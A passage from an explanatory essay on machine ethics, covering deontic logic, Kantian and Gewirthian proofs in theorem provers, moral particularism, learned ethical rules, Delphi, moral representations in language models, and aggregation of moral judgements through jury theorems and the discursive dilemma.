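Statements 1 and 2 imply O(t) by the first rule, so Jones ought to tell them. Statements 3 and 4 imply O(¬t), so he ought not to tell them. The second rule does not allow both, so the four statements are inconsistent, although a sensible person could believe all of them.

Writing the conditionals differently creates another problem. If statement 2 becomes h → O(t), it follows from statement 4 alone, because in this logic any conditional with a false "if" part is true. If statement 3 becomes O(¬h → ¬t), it follows from statement 1 alone, for a similar reason. But in English no statement in the set follows from the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that many such systems make sets like Chisholm's either inconsistent or redundant.

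Statement 3 is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which van der Torre and Tan define as one that is in force only if someone has violated another obligation. Duties to apologise or pay compensation are of this kind, so a machine that deals with people would need them. *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people. If such a robot used the standard system and its code of ethics included a set like Chisholm's, it could prove that any action, however harmful, was permissible, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. People would therefore have to choose a logic that can handle such cases.

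One repair is to make obligations conditional. O(t | h) means that t ought to be true given h, and it holds if t is true in the best of the situations where h is true. It is best overall if Jones goes and tells his neighbours. If he stays at home, it is better that he hasn't told them. So O(t | h) and O(¬t | ¬h) are both true, and they don't conflict because they apply under different conditions. José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a more elaborate logic of this kind, which also separates what someone ideally ought to do from what they ought to do given the options they still have. In the example, once it is settled that Jones won't go, he actually ought to keep quiet, even though ideally he would have gone and told them. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) describes an implementation of this logic in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs and helps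 people find them.

### Kant in a theorem prover

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considers three views of how a machine could apply the categorical imperative, Kant's name for the basic moral law. On the simplest view, the machine deduces what to do from the facts and checks for consistency. The second uses *non-monotonic* reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion, as when you learn that someone made a promise at gunpoint. On the third, deliberating is like revising a set of beliefs to keep them coherent. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers also warns that a pure consistency test may be vacuous, because it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. The programs written since then avoid this by adding premises about how the world works.

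Singh represents a maxim as a circumstance, an act and a goal. A maxim is wrong if its goal would not be achieved when everyone acted on it. She added this principle to Carmo and Jones's logic in about 100 lines of code. She used Isabelle's tools to confirm that the principle does not already follow from the logic, and that adding it does not make the logic inconsistent. She had to exclude maxims whose circumstances contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", because they would have produced a contradiction.

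To prove that lying is wrong, Singh defined a lie as a knowing falsehood whose goal requires somebody to believe it. She added the premise that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. A lie therefore fails to achieve its goal if everyone tells it, so lying is wrong. A joke can also be a knowing falsehood, but its goal does not require anyone to believe it, so Isabelle proved from the same premise that joking is permissible.

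Singh then took up Kant's case of the murderer who comes looking for your friend. Kant thought you must not lie to him. Korsgaard argues that you may, because the murderer has to hide what he is planning, so your maxim is to lie to a liar. Even if everyone lied to people like him, he would believe you, since he thinks you don't know who he is. If he announces his plan, this argument doesn't apply, and Korsgaard thinks you should refuse to answer. Singh wrote down three assumptions for Korsgaard's argument, and Isabelle proved that the lie is permissible, as Korsgaard concludes. But Singh notes that the proof did not use those assumptions, because they were too weak to produce a prohibition.

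Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, such as whether obligations ever contradict each other and whether the system can forbid natural acts like killing. Her version passed all eight, a formalisation based on Moshe Kroy's 1976 work passed two, and the logic without any Kantian principle passed none. These results show that the earlier attempt missed important parts of the theory, but they are weaker evidence that Singh's version is right, because she used the same tests while developing it.

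Olson's newer logic has explicit operators for causing, willing and acting for a purpose. This is the argument about Karli's promise, in which Olson supplied the factual premises in steps 1 to 3 by hand:

1. Somebody else also wants money to travel. If everyone who wants it makes false promises, that person makes one.
2. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. So nobody believes them.
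3. A promise gets you the money only if the other person believes it. So Karli's promise won't get her the money.
4. By acting on her maxim, Karli takes her promise to be a way of getting the money. So she wills both that it works and that it doesn't.

All the premises concern facts rather than morality, which is an advance on programs like Lanzarone and Gobbo's, which had to be given rules about which motives excuse a lie. But the premise in step 2 is false in our world, where people make false promises every day and others still believe promises. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add expressions such as "few" and "most" to the logic. The premise is also so strong that it makes the universal law unnecessary. Karli's own false promise would be enough to stop everyone believing promises, so the contradiction follows from her maxim alone, whereas Kant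 meant it to come from everyone acting as she does.

The derivation of the duty to help has a different flaw. Olson shows that it is wrong for Karli to help nobody for the sake of free time. The rule for turning prohibitions into obligations keeps the purpose the same, so the resulting duty is to help somebody for the sake of free time. Kant did not think that this was the reason to help people.

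### Proving that every agent has rights

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle from even less, the bare fact that someone acts for a purpose. His *principle of generic consistency* holds that every agent must accept that all agents, including itself, have rights to freedom and well-being. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
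2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
3. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
4. So I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
5. Every agent can reason in the same way, so every agent has this right.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded this argument in Isabelle/HOL, using an extended version of Carmo and Jones's logic. A standard laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. Their aim was to show that a computer can handle an ethical theory of this complexity, not to defend Gewirth. They note that a 2017 system by Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord could not do so without significant simplifications. That system automates the doctrine of double effect, which says it can be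 permissible to cause a harm that you foresee but don't intend. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents a general framework for building and testing such theories, and also uses Gewirth's argument as a case study.

To make the argument valid, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated:

- If an agent must regard something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.
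- If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. (This strengthens Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can".)
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if, and only if, that state is not actually possible.

They describe the problems they fixed as minor, but most of the argument depends on the premise about goodness. They introduce it as an instrumental obligation, like that of someone who ought to leave now because she wants to catch a train. Three steps later in the proof, it becomes an obligation on everyone else not to interfere. A sceptic can agree that she needs freedom for all her purposes and still deny that other people owe it to her. The premise about interference is also odd because, taken literally, it implies that if an earthquake makes your well-being impossible, somebody has interfered with it.

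The proof is still useful, because a reader who rejects Gewirth's conclusion can now find the exact premise to reject, which is close to what Leibniz wanted from calculation. But the proof does not show that every rational agent must accept the conclusion, because a rational agent could refuse the premises.

### Choosing the maxim

Kantian programs also need someone to state the maxim, and one act fits many descriptions. Olson points out that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" could truly describe Karli murdering Jan, and a maxim worded that way might pass the test. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." So few people have that name that their lies would not destroy trust, so the maxim passes. A bad description can also make an innocent act fail the test. A man's maxim might be to marry a man because he wants to spend his life with him.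 Critics object that the human race would die out if all men did the same. Kantians reply that his real maxim is to marry the man he loves, which everyone can act on.

Logic cannot determine which of these descriptions to use, because they are all true and the prover can derive a valid verdict from each. Choosing the most detailed description would not help either, since the John Doe maxim is more detailed than "I will lie to get some easy money" and clearly worse.

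Kantians have a good reply in some of these cases. The test applies to the principle the agent actually acts on, and John Doe would tell the same lie if his name were Richard Roe, so his name is not part of that principle. But some frauds do depend on an unusual circumstance, such as an error that only one bank has made, and the fraudster can sincerely include it in his maxim. The problem is worse for a machine deciding what to do, because it may not have a principle yet, and a person or another part of the machine has to write one.

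Olson tries to prevent tailored maxims by leaving out the circumstances, so that a maxim contains only an act and a purpose. This rules out conditions like "when my name is John Doe", but it can also rule out circumstances that matter. Lying to save a friend from a false accusation and lying to save a friend from a true one would have the same maxim, unless the description of the act or the purpose included the difference.

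The philosopher Barbara Herman suggested that people learn *rules of moral salience* as they grow up, which direct their attention to features such as pain or deception before they apply Kant's test. This is plausible as an account of people. It also means that a good deal of moral knowledge comes before the test, and Olson accepts that choosing descriptions probably still requires moral judgement. (Some philosophers go further and deny that any set of principles could capture morality.)

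### Letting a trained model choose

If people learn which features matter, perhaps a machine can too. *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (2023) discusses a proposal by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson that uses both logic and neural networks to program machines with Kantian principles expressed in deontic logic. Sanwoolu (2025) argues in *Kantian deontology for AI* that trained models could supply the maxims.

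She is answering an objection from Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Dancy, who hold that Kant's test can be used to judge a maxim but gives no method for forming one. In Dancy's example, causing someone pain is wrong, but not if the pain is a legal punishment for an offence. It is wrong again if the court convicted an innocent person. The test provides no way to decide which of these facts belongs in the maxim.

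Sanwoolu replies that people form maxims by *practical judgment*, moving back and forth between rules and cases. Suppose you have promised to give Toby $5,000. You start with the maxim "always keep promises", then notice that you made this one under duress. You revise the maxim to allow breaking such promises, and test the new version. She thinks that transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, have a functional equivalent of this ability. They interpret each word by weighing its relation to the words around it, so they can tell that "lies" means something different in "speak no lies" and "he lies down".

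The analogy is weak, because someone could understand every word of a confession and still not see why duress matters. A better argument is that these models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people owe each other, so they may have picked up which facts people consider relevant. Sanwoolu tried this on Google's Gemini in 2024. She told it that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked it to state his maxim as a Kantian would and test it.

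Gemini's first maxim was to use an inefficient oven even though it wastes energy and resources, which failed. When she asked for other possible maxims, it offered three:

- to use whatever appliances are available, regardless of efficiency, which would probably fail;
- to use this oven because he cannot afford a better one, which might pass or fail depending on the framing;
- to use it just this once while working towards a more sustainable solution, which was more likely to pass.

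Sanwoolu thinks the maxim about money suggests that the model can simulate sensitivity to morally relevant facts. A thoughtful person would certainly ask about money. But she had told Gemini nothing about Harry's finances, so it was listing facts that might matter rather than noticing one that did. Harry could also get nearly any verdict by choosing among the maxims, and "just this once" looks a lot like the tailoring that worried Singh. Newer models would probably suggest better maxims, but Harry would still have to say which one was his, or someone would have to choose for him.

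Sanwoolu concedes that an AI system cannot be a moral agent in Kant's sense, because it lacks free will and does not act out of respect for the moral law. She also notes that Gemini rejected the maxim about available appliances because of its consequences, such as a halt to innovation, whereas a Kantian would look for a contradiction in Harry's will. To improve on this, she suggests training models on the behaviour of people who reason as Kantians, so that the models learn to form and test maxims the same way. Somebody would first have to decide which people reason well, and they could not use the universal law test to decide this without already having maxims to test.

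Her reply also gives up much of the appeal of using logic. A theorem prover can guarantee that a verdict follows from a maxim, but if a trained model writes the maxim, the verdict is only as reliable as the model. The same is true of a robot that performs only actions it can prove permissible. If its model describes a killing as the destruction of a collection of cells, the robot could validly prove that the killing is permissible.

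## Learning moral judgement from cases

A Kantian program can't test an act until someone has described it well, and people seem to learn to describe acts well from examples rather than from rules. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that the same is true of moral knowledge in general. A kind person, for example, reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, which takes more than a tendency to spare people's feelings. They have to recognise cases where an act would upset one person but another person has a right to it, and the right is what matters. McDowell therefore describes virtue as a single complex sensitivity to what situations require.

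A body of moral knowledge is *codifiable* if it can be written down as a finite set of principles. Each right judgement would then follow by deduction from a principle and a fact about the situation. McDowell thinks it quite implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook is codifiable. However subtle the code, he argues, its author would meet cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong to her, even though she hadn't changed her mind. He agrees with Aristotle that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part.

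But if no rule guides the kind person, it is unclear what makes her judgements consistent. McDowell answers with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning to add 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. His answers up to 1000 fit "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4" equally well. No finite stretch of behaviour can show which rule a person has grasped, yet we are confident that people will write 1002 after 1000. McDowell thinks this confidence rests on a shared human sense of which things are similar, not on a mental mechanism that the rule sets in motion. If arithmetic depends on that shared sense, he sees no reason to demand a firmer basis for ethics.

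This is a good answer to the worry about consistency, but it gives no independent reason to think that morality is uncodifiable. Adding 2 depends on the same shared sense, yet anyone can write down the rule and program a calculator to follow it. The case for uncodifiability has to rest on the claim that exceptions will always turn up, and McDowell defends that claim mostly by appealing to how plausible it looks to "an unprejudiced eye".

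### Reasons that change sides

To explain why exceptions keep turning up, Jonathan Dancy proposed a *holism of reasons*, on which a feature counting in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. In one of his examples, you borrow a book from someone, which is normally a reason to return it to her, but then find out that she stole it from the library. The fact that you borrowed it from her is now no reason to return it to her, not even one that a stronger reason outweighs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason either way.

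*Moral particularism* is the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on general principles. Some particularists deny that there are any true moral principles. The strongest defensible version is perhaps more cautious, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. It allows that there may be some principles but holds that they are "at best crutches", which a morally sensitive person would not need and which might even lead people into error. Dancy, himself a particularist, thinks that a principle drawn from past cases can remind people how important a feature can be, as Smith (2006) reports in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*.

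Believers in principles can accept holism and write the exceptions into the principle. "Return what you borrow to the lender, unless she stole it" deals with the library book, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* considers a similar repair, that killing is wrong except in self-defence. Particularists answer that even when the repaired principle gives the right verdict, the features of the case, not the principle, make the act right or wrong. They may be correct, but a program only has to produce the right verdicts.

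A program can also handle reasons that count differently in different cases. A two-line program could encode the rule that you should return a borrowed book to the lender if she owns it and to the library if she stole it from there. Having borrowed the book from her is then a strong reason to return it to her in the first case and no reason in the second. So holism alone doesn't make morality uncodifiable. Particularists must also claim that the list of exceptions never ends, or at least that no finite text covers it.

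### The pattern argument

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, that this claim can't be right if people are able to learn moral words at all. They start from how descriptive facts change our verdicts. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and judge that she acted rightly. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to the first verdict. Their argument goes roughly like this:

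1. People learn the words "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of cases.
2. They go on to apply these words competently to new cases.
3. If wrong acts had nothing in common that one could describe in non-moral terms, no limited set of examples could prepare anyone for the next case.
4. So wrong acts must share some pattern that people pick up, even if it is enormously complicated.

The pattern may be a set of alternatives rather than a single feature. Wittgenstein thought that games have nothing in common except being games, and that they resemble each other the way members of a family do. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that games could still share a pattern made of alternatives. Perhaps every game has a winner, takes skill, or passes the time in some particular way.

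*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) collects four replies on behalf of particularists. One, from Jay Garfield, is that people's minds are limited, so any pattern they can learn would have to be fairly short and clear. Somebody should therefore have managed to state it, but nobody has produced a convincing statement even for "game". The argument is weaker than it looks, because people learn many things they can't state, such as how to recognise a face.

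Two more replies explain how people learn words without finding anything common to all the cases. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. She concluded that they learn the features of typical birds, which atypical birds may lack. John Horty's work on *defaults* suggests that people learn generalisations with exceptions. If you hear that Tweety is a bird, you infer that Tweety flies, but you withdraw the inference if you then hear that Tweety is a penguin.

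The last reply comes from McDowell, who thinks our response to the cases may be what unites them. Tsu illustrates this with an elderly man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would regard this as filial piety. An outsider could watch several such performances, notice everything they had in common, and still not know why anyone calls them pious. To learn the word, he would have to learn to see things as the local people do. McDowell adds that it doesn't help to suppose that pupils extract a formula from their few examples, because guessing the right formula would be at least as remarkable as simply carrying on correctly.

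Jackson, Pettit and Smith's second argument is that moral words apply because of how things are, so people who use them owe an explanation when they treat similar things differently. If you oppose contraception because it is unnatural, someone will ask why you don't oppose spectacles. These demands would make little sense if wrong acts had no descriptive pattern in common. Tsu answers that people use the word "jade" consistently for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. All jade is either jadeite or nephrite, but he thinks a pattern of this sort is too trivial to codify anything. It would be enough for a machine, which could test for each mineral in turn, but in ethics nobody has a complete list of the alternatives.

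Moral words may not be unusual in seeming impossible to capture fully in other terms. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that factors not specific to evaluation can explain why evaluative words seem this way.

### Computable but not statable as principles

The replies from Rosch and Horty deny that people learn a feature common to all the cases, but they describe procedures a computer can carry out. A program can store typical cases of wrongdoing, measure how closely a new case resembles them, and classify it accordingly. Programmers can write defaults in a non-monotonic logic, like the one Powers considered for Kantian machines. If McDowell is right, a program would need a model of human responses as well as a description of the act, but its judgement would still be a computation if those responses are computable. So even if particularists are right that principles don't capture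 morality, a computer could still produce the verdicts.

This depends on what counts as a principle. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts *supervenience*, which says that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. So, in the abstract, a table exists that pairs every possible situation with its correct moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides refuse to call this table a principle because it is full of irrelevant detail, lists an immense number of alternatives, and explains nothing. A trained neural network would fall somewhere between the table and a principle. It is finite, so someone could print out its billions of numbers, but no one could cite them as a reason for a moral judgement.

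The table doesn't guarantee that a program exists, because it may be infinite and have no pattern that a program could exploit. Richard Holton has suggested that a principle explains each moral truth, although no finite set of principles explains them all. Even if he is right, ethics might be computable, just as a short program can produce all of the infinitely many true sums. That depends on whether some finite procedure can generate the principles as cases require them, and nobody has shown that one can or that none could.

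The pattern argument gives some reason to expect a pattern, but only in the verdicts of people who have learned to use moral words. Those people could all be making the same mistake, so the argument more strongly supports the hope of building a program that judges as competent people do than one that judges correctly.

### A rule learned from four cases

If people can pick up a pattern from cases, perhaps a program can too. After their utilitarian program Jeremy, Anderson and Anderson turned to the theory that W. D. Ross published in 1930. Ross held that we have several *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, each of which another duty can outweigh. For example, your promise to clean your elderly parents' gutters today may conflict with helping a friend you owe a favour, whose car has broken down. Ross offered only intuition for deciding between such duties. Anderson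 and Anderson wanted a principle for this, and hoped a computer could find one in cases where experts agree.

Their model was John Rawls's method of generalising from judgements about cases, testing the generalisation on more cases, and repeating. The state in which principles and judgements have been adjusted until they agree is called *reflective equilibrium*. They applied the idea to one medical dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The procedure goes like this:

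1. Score each option on three duties: respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing or allowing harm) and beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare). The scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for strong fulfilment, with 0 if the duty isn't involved.
2. Record which option ethicists consider right in a few of the cases.
3. Have the computer search for a rule that fits those answers.
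4. Apply the rule to the remaining cases and compare the results with the ethicists' views.

In one of their cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands the consequences, and the complications that the drug would prevent are not likely to be severe. The scores are:

| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +2 | −1 |
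| Nonmaleficence | −1 | +1 |
| Beneficence | −1 | +1 |

If the doctor simply added up the scores, accepting the patient's decision would get 0 and trying again would get +1, so she would try again. But medical ethicists say she should accept it, so the computer has to learn how the duties interact.

For step 3, the Andersons used *inductive logic programming*, which searches for logical rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. A simplified search might start with "always try again". That rule wrongly covers the man who refuses the antibiotic, so the program adds the condition that the refusal isn't fully autonomous. If the rule still covers cases where the doctor should accept, the program adds another condition. If the rule now misses cases where she should try again, the program adds an alternative after an "or".

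The scoring scheme allows 18 cases of this dilemma. Given the right answers to four of them, the computer found a rule that also gave the right answers to the other 14. The rule is that the doctor should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or seriously violate beneficence. The man's refusal is fully autonomous, so under this rule the doctor should accept it. Anderson and Anderson believe that the rule was implicit in ethicists' judgements but that nobody had stated it before. They used it in MedEthEx, a program that advises on such dilemmas, and in EthEl, which decides when to remind patients to take their medication and when to report a refusal to a supervisor.

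The rule also shows that holism and codifiability are compatible. Under it, preventing harm is a reason to challenge a patient's refusal only when that refusal isn't fully autonomous.

Getting all fourteen answers right is less impressive than it sounds. There are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, ways to fill in the missing answers, but the program found the right one because it was looking for a compact rule about three duties that people had already chosen. People had also scored the cases on those duties. A doctor with a frightened patient may find it very hard to tell whether his refusal of treatment is fully autonomous, and once she has decided, the rule adds little. The answers counted as right came from a discussion of similar cases by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, which Anderson and Anderson believe reflects a consensus.

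They planned to add a duty, a morally relevant feature or a finer scale whenever ethicists gave different verdicts on two cases with identical scores. This is sensible engineering, but it means that no pair of verdicts could count against the assumption that a principle exists. Particularists would expect the additions to go on forever. The fair test would be whether they become rarer as the system handles new cases, and 18 cases are far too few to tell.

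### Networks trained on verdicts

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn to make moral judgements without principles. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, it receives a case and produces a verdict, and an algorithm compares the verdict with the right answer and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network may also give good answers to cases it was not trained on.

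In 2006, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network to classify short descriptions of people killing others or letting them die, with various motives and consequences, as acceptable or unacceptable. He then tested it on new cases. He concluded that some non-trivial classification may be possible without explicit use of moral principles, as Dancy had hoped. But he thought that principles best explain how people reclassify cases. Someone who changes her mind about a case usually compares it with others and asks which difference matters. Guarini's network couldn't do this, so its verdicts would change only if somebody changed its training.

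Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, applied the same approach on a far larger scale. They further trained a language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains about 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations, mostly by people in the United States. Delphi took a situation described in ordinary English and returned a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". People who checked its verdicts on new situations agreed with about 92% of them. Its verdicts could also change with context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong.

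Members of the public soon found much worse answers. Delphi labelled genocide acceptable if it made everybody happy, and its answers ranked people's moral standing by race and sex. The genocide answer suggests that a pleasant phrase could outweigh a terrible act in the same sentence. The 92% score doesn't rule out errors like this, because the test situations resembled the training situations, whereas users could type anything.

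In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, the team describes Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million examples, as a system for predicting the moral judgements of people in the United States. They acknowledge that it has limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They link their approach to Rawls's method of starting from people's judgements, and propose combining learned judgements with explicit moral constraints.

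### Moral judgement from text

Large language models learn about morality without a special collection of verdicts. In *pretraining*, the first of two main stages, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text. Learning what people are ashamed of helps it predict how a sentence like "He was ashamed because he had" continues. In *post-training*, developers shape how the model answers questions. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Developers don't have to program in a moral theory, although they often write guidelines for what makes a good answer.

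Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the results of this learning inside 14 models. They used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they gave each model short scenarios that involved it and others that didn't, and averaged the model's internal activity over each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of possible internal states. They then checked whether Reddit posts that human readers had labelled with that concern lay further along this direction than other posts.

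The distinctions appeared for all five concerns in all seven models that had only been through pretraining. Post-training strengthened some and weakened others, but did not create them. When Yu and colleagues pushed a model's internal state along one of the directions, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted the same way in nearly every case. The distinctions therefore affect what the models write.

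This is good evidence that text alone can teach a model to distinguish kinds of moral concern. But some of the separations were slight, even though the researchers reported each one at the layer of the model where it was largest. Recognising that a post is about loyalty is also very different from judging whether loyalty should take priority in a particular case.

### Predicting verdicts and reasoning about them

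All these systems learn to give the answers that people give or prefer. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) object that predicting people's moral judgements is not the same as reasoning well about morality. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller, so the system might say that 8 divided by ½ is 4, when the answer is 16. Kilov and colleagues think that Delphi similarly models common moral intuitions without the deeper competence that moral reasoning requires.

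The analogy is right about mistakes, but prediction sometimes requires reasoning. To predict expert mathematicians' answers to unsolved problems, a system would have to do a lot of mathematics. Similarly, a system that could predict what careful people would conclude about a new moral problem, after long reflection and with all the facts, might have to work through much of the same reasoning. How much a system has to reason therefore depends heavily on whose verdicts it learns to predict and in what conditions, and Delphi learned from quick judgements about short descriptions.

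Rewording a case is one way to test what a system has learned. In a 2022 study cited by Kilov and colleagues, language models did better than people on a set of ethical questions, but Joshua Albrecht and colleagues could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. Two descriptions with the same morally relevant facts have the same correct verdict, so a model that judges them differently must be wrong about at least one.

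These reversals show that the models' high scores didn't measure a reliable grasp of the moral facts. They don't quite show that the models were predicting people instead of reasoning, because the models also made basic moral errors that people rarely make. A perfect predictor of human verdicts would have made only human errors, and would have changed its answer only where people change theirs. The models of 2022 were therefore imperfect predictors as well as unreliable reasoners. (Later models need tests of their own.)

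Huang, Kwak and An (2026) point out in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* that the accuracy of a model's final answers can't distinguish principled reasoning from coincidental agreement. The steps a model writes down might seem better evidence of whether it is reasoning. The researchers had three models reason about moral cases in four steps, and used another model to divide 100 points among five ethical theories at each step, according to how much the step relied on each. The theory with the most points changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time.

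A modest change in emphasis could count as a switch between theories, because the leading theory at a step most often got only about 35 of the 100 points, when an even split would give each theory 20. The third step also asked the models to consider several perspectives, so the switching may be less opportunistic than it sounds. In a related experiment, Huang and colleagues made models stick to one theory throughout, and agreement with the benchmarks' answers fell from about 61% to 53%. This would not surprise a particularist, who thinks a good judge attends to whatever matters in the case, whichever theory mentions it. The written steps also may not be the ones that produced the verdict, a problem that MYCIN's rules avoided.

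The comparison with mathematics fails when someone has to mark the answers. We can show that 4 is the wrong answer by multiplying it by ½, whatever most people say. Researchers usually score a moral verdict by comparing it with other people's verdicts, so a system that judged better than those people would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Anderson and Anderson note that people now generally accept that slavery is wrong, though they once did not. A program trained and scored on the verdicts of a society that accepted slavery would have lost marks for judging it wrong.

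## Combining and correcting the judgements of many people

A machine could try to improve on people's moral judgements instead of copying them, mistakes included. It could pool the judgements of many people, so that one person's mistake cancels out another's. It could correct the judgements by working out what people would say if they knew the facts and weren't tired or prejudiced. Or it could make the judgements coherent by finding principles that fit most of them and revising the ones that don't fit. If any of these methods worked, the machine would reach better verdicts than most people do, starting from ordinary human judgements.

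### When a majority is wiser than its members

The argument for pooling judgements goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three judges vote on a question with two possible answers, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as more judges join.

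If each judge is right only 40% of the time, then by the same calculation a majority vote of three judges is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 judges is right about 2% of the time. So pooling judgements this way reduces accuracy on any question where people are more likely to be wrong than right.

Dietrich and Spiekermann note in *Jury Theorems* that the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems is that one of the options is objectively correct. Someone who thinks that moral claims only express commitments can't use Condorcet's theorem to show that the majority is right, because on that view no option is objectively correct.

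The assumption that judges err independently is a problem even for people who believe in moral facts. Suppose a third of the questions touch on a prejudice that all the judges share. Each judge is right 20% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the others, so still 60% of the time overall. But the majority of three judges is now right 63.2% of the time, and the majority of a very large crowd only about two-thirds of the time, because the crowd gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the questions touched by the prejudice wrong. About four out of five judges share each of the mistakes caused by the prejudice.

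In a 2016 paper with the same title, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the independence and competence of voters are fundamentally in tension, as these judges illustrate. Across all the questions together, the judges are competent, but they aren't independent, because one judge's mistake is a sign that the question involves the prejudice and that the others have probably gone wrong too. If we consider only the prejudiced questions, the judges are independent but far from competent. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors usually see a single body of evidence, which can mislead all of them. In much the same way, a shared moral education can mislead everyone who grew up with it.

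### Consistent members, inconsistent group

Many moral verdicts depend on the answers to several questions, and pooling the answers separately can produce a contradiction. Take a simplified version of the rule that Anderson and Anderson's program learned: a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if, and only if, the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would do harm. Three members of an ethics committee all accept this rule, but they disagree about a particular patient:

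| | Is the refusal less than fully autonomous? | Would accepting it do harm? | Should the doctor challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the committee as a whole accepts the rule, accepts that both of its conditions hold, and rejects the conclusion. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

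List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved in 2002 that the trouble isn't confined to majority voting. If the questions include two separate propositions and their conjunction, no method of combining judgements can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent set of answers from each member;
- give every member the same influence;
- settle each proposition by looking only at the members' answers to that proposition, in the same way for all of them;
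- always return a complete and consistent set of answers.

More computing power does not help, because the theorem covers every possible method. A machine that pools judgements has to give up one of the theorem's conditions, and which one it gives up can change the verdict. If it takes votes only on the two conditions in the doctor's case and deduces the rest, the verdict is that she should challenge the patient. If it takes a vote only on the final question, the verdict is that she should accept the refusal. The first method lets the group give reasons for its decision, but the doctor then does something that two of the three members think is wrong.

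List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that majority voting is consistent, at least with an odd number of members, if the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who say yes all stand to one side of those who say no. The ethics committee can't be lined up this way. The first member has to stand at one end, because she alone would challenge the patient, but then one of the two conditions always has a "no" between two "yes" answers. Discussion might produce the right structure in some groups, if people came to agree on what they mainly disagree about, but nothing guarantees it.

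### A vote of 1.3 million people

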